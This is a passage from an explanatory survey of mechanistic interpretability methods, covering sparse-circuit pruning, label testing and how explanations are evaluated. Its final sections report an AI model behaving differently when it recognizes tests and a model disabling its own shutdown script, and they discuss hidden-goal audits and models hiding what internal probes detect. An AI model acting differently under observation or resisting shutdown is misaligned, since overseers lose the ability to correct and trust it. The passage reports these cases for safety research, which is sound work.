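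Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network with cosets, the equal-sized classes into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In the simplest case, the classes of the two inputs determine the class of the answer. For 9 + 7 on the clock, the inputs leave remainders of 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must leave a remainder of 1, which limits it to 1, 4, 7 or 10. The same reasoning with division by 4 limits it to 4, 8 or 12, and only 4 is in both lists.

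Both methods get every clock sum right, so outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs as their standard and found both earlier accounts incomplete. They proposed a more detailed mechanism, the ρ-set circuit, and checked it with compact proofs as well.

An unskilled proof can also give a poor bound, so the failure of the earlier accounts is not decisive by itself. But the attempt made the researchers specify the mechanism in enough detail to calculate with, and it led to a third account instead of confirming either of the first two. Two serious accounts of such small networks both fell short, so accounts of much larger networks may too.

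### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can learn little about language from tiny arithmetic networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers tried to simplify language models themselves. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

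The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the model as follows:

1. Attach an on-off mask to every node. A node is one neuron, one channel in an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Replace the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the training text.
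3. Train the masks, but not the model, to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes that remain.
4. Choose the smallest circuit that reaches a set loss, usually 0.15, and measure its size by the number of connections.

Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (an ordinary model with few zero weights) that had the same loss on the training text. Removing a circuit's nodes from the sparse model while leaving the rest intact severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

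The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections in total, so the explanation leaves out most of what they do in the model.

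Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, a long nested list should dilute the average and cause the model to close it with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake. It also made the opposite mistake when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as the mechanism implies. These results are more persuasive than the size of the circuit, because the researchers derived the predictions from the interpretation and tested them on the whole model.

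Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day.

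### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that pruning can create a mechanism instead of revealing the one the model uses.

Drori also tested pruning on a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when rita went to the woods," with "she", but Drori pruned it to answer "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the method did distinguish the two tasks to some extent, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a behavior the model doesn't have.

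Pruning also changed the attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the remaining nodes respond to names and almost nothing else. An explanation based on the pruned circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes meant different things before and after pruning. In the pruned model, one node was active on questions and helped to choose between a question mark and a period. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. A label based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

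The last problem was that pruned circuits could fail on new inputs. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that followed the second rule and put almost no probability on the right pronoun in same-gender sentences. This is a worse form of the last-name problem in Wang and colleagues' dataset, because here the circuit actually computes the false algorithm.

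Part of the explanation may be normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each contribute 1 toward the right answer, and the model divides their total by an overall size of 20, giving 0.5. If pruning leaves only one of those nodes and the overall size falls to 2, the result is still 0.5, although nine tenths of the signal is gone. With the original divisor, it would be 1/20. When Drori kept the original divisor, circuits became much larger. They also generalized better in one model but worse in another, so normalization is not the whole problem.

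*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) takes a similar precaution with circuits in an image model by never letting the divisor fall below its value in the full model. It reports that pruning made the model's weights, but not its computation, more modular. The model was pruned after ordinary training, so this result doesn't show that training with sparse weights would fail in the same way.

Drori's examples show what can happen when researchers optimize circuits for size and task performance, but not how often OpenAI's circuits have the same faults, because the two used different ablation methods. OpenAI's researchers used mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter was surprised by the switch, having generally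 found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits.

Another commenter had seen similar failures and attributed them to the search for circuits. In a large enough graph, a search can find sets of important nodes whose removal has effects that cancel out, so that the remaining circuit gives the right answer. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to maximize the loss. A circuit that depends on a convenient pattern of removals would then fail. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input.

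### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the weight may have other roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles. For each weight, they found the places in the text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote rules describing those places, such as "the token is a number from a certain list".

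To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule $f$ applies. A second test restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover little of the damage from removing it. If the first restoration recovers 80% of the damage and the second recovers 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

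The percentages of nonzero weights that passed depended heavily on whether the test used new text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the advantage grows under the stricter test. But most nonzero weights have no reliable description even in the sparse models. A rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so it is far from a full account of the algorithm.

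### Few active neurons, one prompt at a time

The model in *Sparse Transformer* is sparse in a different way. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token. To test how readable the neurons are, a language model described each one and then used the description to predict where it would be active. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with about the same loss and 50% for guessing.

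After finding the 11-neuron circuit for "eat", the researchers tried 15 more prompts. For each one, they added neurons until the circuit alone gave the right word at least 95% of the probability the full model gave it. They succeeded on 14 of the 15 using at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

Those figures measure sufficiency. The picture is less tidy when the circuit's neurons are removed from the full model:

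| Prompt | Next word | Neurons needed | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She drank the hot soup and felt much" | better | 10 | 4% |
| "She put on her shoes and ran out the" | door | 49 | 2% |
| "The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden" | treasure | 12 | 61% |
| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 90% |

The last column shows the share of the original probability that remained, which was more than 30% in six of the 14 successful cases. Three neurons can produce "mirror" on their own, but removing them has little effect, presumably because other neurons support the same word. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit would be the best of the set because it is the smallest, but it omits most of what produces the answer.

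Each circuit also explains the model's prediction on only one prompt. The search can choose any neurons that make one word more likely in one sentence, even if they don't work in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* sets a harder requirement, that each circuit work across a whole task. The median of 12 neurons shows that individual predictions have compact causes in this model, but explaining a general ability could take more.

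### What carries over to ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results on leading language models. Success on the small networks is much weaker evidence that a method will work on language models, because each small network performs only one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many.

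*Sparse Transformer* gives some idea of how much harder this sharing makes the task. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192 neurons. Each sparse neuron's role was spread mainly over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed signals for body parts, verbs and expressions of time. Even with a correct list of such neurons, most of the interpretation would still have to be done.

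A researcher also can't read the important connections off a dense model's weights. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series published by Anthropic, reports that both helpful and harmful connections occur at every size of weight. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections it studied increased the loss by only about 0.01. A diagram of the largest weights could therefore include many connections that never matter and omit some that do.

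To connect the two kinds of model directly, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The mistake on long nested lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the two kinds of model sometimes share mechanisms.

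These results are preliminary. A sparse model joined to a dense one is also another replacement model, so it can match the dense model's behavior by different steps. The researchers do not expect to explain a leading model completely this way. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of behavior, such as deception or refusal. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

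## Judging an explanation by what it predicts and what it is good for

OpenAI's researchers used their account of bracket counting to predict a mistake, then found it in the whole model. Wang and colleagues had tried the same kind of test on GPT-2 small. If the model picks a name by discarding the one that occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. As a control, they added a sentence about John instead.

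| Sentences | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does no harm, but the prediction was only partly right. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm discards both names and leaves no basis for choosing between them, which would give an error rate of about 50%. The model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of cases, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original dataset.

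They add that these sentences are so simple that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. This makes the circuit look less useful. The extra mistakes are evidence against the last-name interpretation, but they are weaker evidence for the list of 26 heads, because anyone who suspected that the model looks for repeated names could have made the same prediction without identifying any heads.

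### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) turns this kind of test into a general method and applies it to five tasks. Researchers identify the mechanism that produces a model's correct answers on familiar inputs. They then check whether the model uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar input and, if so, predict a correct answer.

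An explanation can also predict behavior well and still be wrong about its cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of open and close parentheses, so a model could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting parentheses. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which the models never saw in training.

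Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where more parentheses have closed than opened. Models that had such a head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. To test whether these heads carry out the rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models whose heads always attended more to the violations. But it rose in models with a much more common type of head, which attends to violations or to the other positions depending on how the string ends. Having this type of head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the head lowered the model's accuracy under that rule.

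Li and colleagues accept this result because they aim to predict behavior, whether or not the mechanism they describe is real. Philosophers of science call this view instrumentalism, as opposed to realism. However, the method relied on having hundreds of models and knowing which rules they might have learned. A developer with one large model has neither, and would have a greater need for a causal explanation that holds for that model.

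The experiment also shows that an ablation on familiar inputs may reveal little. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### Testing a written label

A feature's label, such as "references to coffee", is a small explanation. Someone who knows only the label should be able to predict which texts activate the feature and what the model will write when a researcher amplifies it.

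Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both predictions:

1. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
2. For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A second language model then has to pick out the set of texts that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

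Labels are usually written from the texts that activate a feature. Such labels passed the input test 86% of the time for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, they passed the output test only 49% of the time. Labels based on the words a feature promotes did better on the output test and worse on the input test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results. For example, one feature was active on texts about business competition but promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that described only the feature's inputs or only its outputs would have been misleading.

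The input test is also lenient. A label like "food and drink" could pass the test for a feature that responds only to coffee, because the test doesn't check how often the label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature with the automated label "references to coffee" that is tied to the token "coff", both when it activates and when researchers amplify it. Features in other layers had the same label but behaved differently.

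Results under intervention still vary widely. *ScopeSAE* (October 2026) identifies features that are more active on helpful or on harmful responses, then changes them and compares the new responses with the originals. With the paper's own autoencoder, amplifying the "helpful" features produced the better response 62.5% of the time, and suppressing them did so 35.0% of the time. A standard autoencoder's "helpful" features were also more active on helpful responses, but amplifying them tended to make responses worse, producing the better response only 26% of the time.

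The strictest test replaces the activations with predictions made from the labels. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on any token, and generated a one-sentence label for each feature. Another language model then used each label and the surrounding text to predict how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose inserted these predictions into Pythia-160M and measured its loss.

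The model did about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. Its loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on only 10–15% of the data. The transcoder without the labels had already lowered performance to the level of a model trained on 25% of the data, and the labels lowered it further.

The reason is mostly arithmetic. The labels correctly ruled out an inactive feature about 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. But with nearly 33,000 inactive features, an error rate of 20% produces

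$$32{,}736 \times 0.2 \approx 6{,}500$$

false alarms on every token, compared with 32 features that are really active. Even at 99% there would be ten false alarms for each active feature. Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by rescaling the predictions, but this also removed many correct ones. The model that made the predictions had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably do better. It would still need labels detailed enough to separate thousands of similar features.

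### Descriptions that reconstruct an activation

Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, describe a whole activation instead of labeling features one by one. One language model writes a description $z$ of the activation $h$, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the writer for accurate reconstruction:

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

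*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) presents the share of variance reconstructed as a quantitative measure of how faithful such a description is, but a description can score well on this measure and still be false. The reward depends on the description only through $\hat{h}(z)$, so a false sentence doesn't lower the reward if the second model can still use it to rebuild the activation, much as two people can communicate in a code whose words don't have their ordinary meanings. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore scores how useful a description is separately from how much of it is made up.

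### Five dimensions and a human reader

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed evaluating every mechanistic explanation on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
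| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior? | Effect on this behavior as a share of the effects on all tested behaviors |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions |

The first four mostly organize tests that researchers already use. The fifth requires experiments with people, who try to predict the model's behavior or repair its errors with and without the explanation:

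$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

$$\text{debugging utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

A third measure is how often different people interpret the same explanation the same way, after correcting for chance. High agreement doesn't make an interpretation right, since most people would agree on what "references to coffee" means even if that explanation were wrong.

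A good explanation can also have low utility. Anyone who reads English would expect "Mary" in the running task, and would match GPT-2 small's preference on 99.3% of sentences without help. The three-step algorithm leads to the same predictions, so it has zero utility, as does the false last-name interpretation. On the sentences that repeat both names, a reader with no explanation would be right 76.6% of the time. A reader who took the algorithm literally would have to guess, and would be right 50% of the time. The algorithm's utility would then be about −27 percentage points, even though it correctly implies that the model will do worse. Human studies therefore need inputs on which people's ordinary expectations are wrong and the explanation leads to a definite prediction.

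Barez and colleagues warn that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is but pay less attention to whether it is faithful. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) is an unintended example. A language model wrote explanations of indirect object identification based on six important heads, and these scored 99% for "quality". Explanations scored higher for mentioning particular heads, attention percentages and both names, so one could name the wrong heads and still do well. Ablating the six heads removed 22% of the logit difference on average, while ablating six random heads removed 29%. The combined faithfulness score was 36.0% for the chosen heads and 35.6% for the random ones. The study used only 50 prompts and no human readers, but it included a comparison with random heads, the kind of baseline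 that Barez and colleagues say is often missing.

They recommend reporting results on all five dimensions, including the unfavorable ones. They concede that other measures are also reasonable and that thresholds for success "may lack theoretical grounding". The framework can show that one explanation is better supported than another, but it doesn't set a score at which an explanation becomes complete.

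### Whether to aim for full understanding

Shlegeris considers faithful explanations infeasible for any model that isn't a toy, so he no longer puts much weight on measures of faithfulness. He thinks researchers who work with model internals should compare their methods on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. He had earlier suggested, as a compromise, searching for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores but judging the project by whether they helped with something else, such as constructing adversarial examples. The sentences that repeat both names would count as a modest success by that standard.

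Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view and moved away from complete reverse engineering, a change Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The accompanying essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends measuring progress with "proxy tasks", which stand in for a larger safety goal and give objective feedback on today's models.

Part of the argument comes from the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on these and improved their scores on measures such as loss recovered, but could not say what a better, still imperfect score meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would generalize better to new kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false, though the team still found the features useful for discovering things nobody had thought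 to look for.

Its main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behavior in the usual tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The result was useful to the auditors even though nobody had a complete explanation of the model.

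But a successful intervention can have several explanations. The direction might represent the model's belief that it is being tested, or subtracting it might make bad behavior more likely for some other reason. The 8% is a good estimate of the model's behavior outside tests only if the first explanation is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a way to control a behavior but does not establish that the model uses the corresponding concept. A steering direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well.

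Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He mainly worries that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Future systems will probably differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of knowing which changes will break it. He compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. He also thinks a detailed view of the mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behavior, such as that a model is secretly scheming or that it isn't.

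Gao agrees that researchers need measurable feedback, but says ambitious work already has it. He favors tests such as causal scrubbing and replacing activations with predictions made from labels. He says every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest versions, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. This answers the complaint that the field has nothing to aim at, though Gao acknowledges that the aim may not be achievable.

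A commenter on his essay doubts that it is, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and even a perfect answer to one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of backup heads and heads that work against the right answer. Another commenter sees a limit on the pragmatic side, since developers who train a model against a signal from its internals reward it for hiding what the signal detects.

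Full understanding can also be unnecessary. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A correct account of the heads and neurons involved might have added nothing to the solution. So an explanation may be true even if it fails to beat a simple method on a practical task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability against such methods selects for whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding.

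The choice of task can reduce this conflict. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do perfectly on a badly designed benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team prefers tasks like one in which some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know the goal, try to discover it. A plausible but false explanation fails this test because the researchers who trained the model know the goal. When the purpose of a project is understanding, the team also accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so Wang and colleagues' test with repeated names qualifies. Passing such a test can show that researchers have found a particular fact about a model, but most of the model's computation could remain unexplained.
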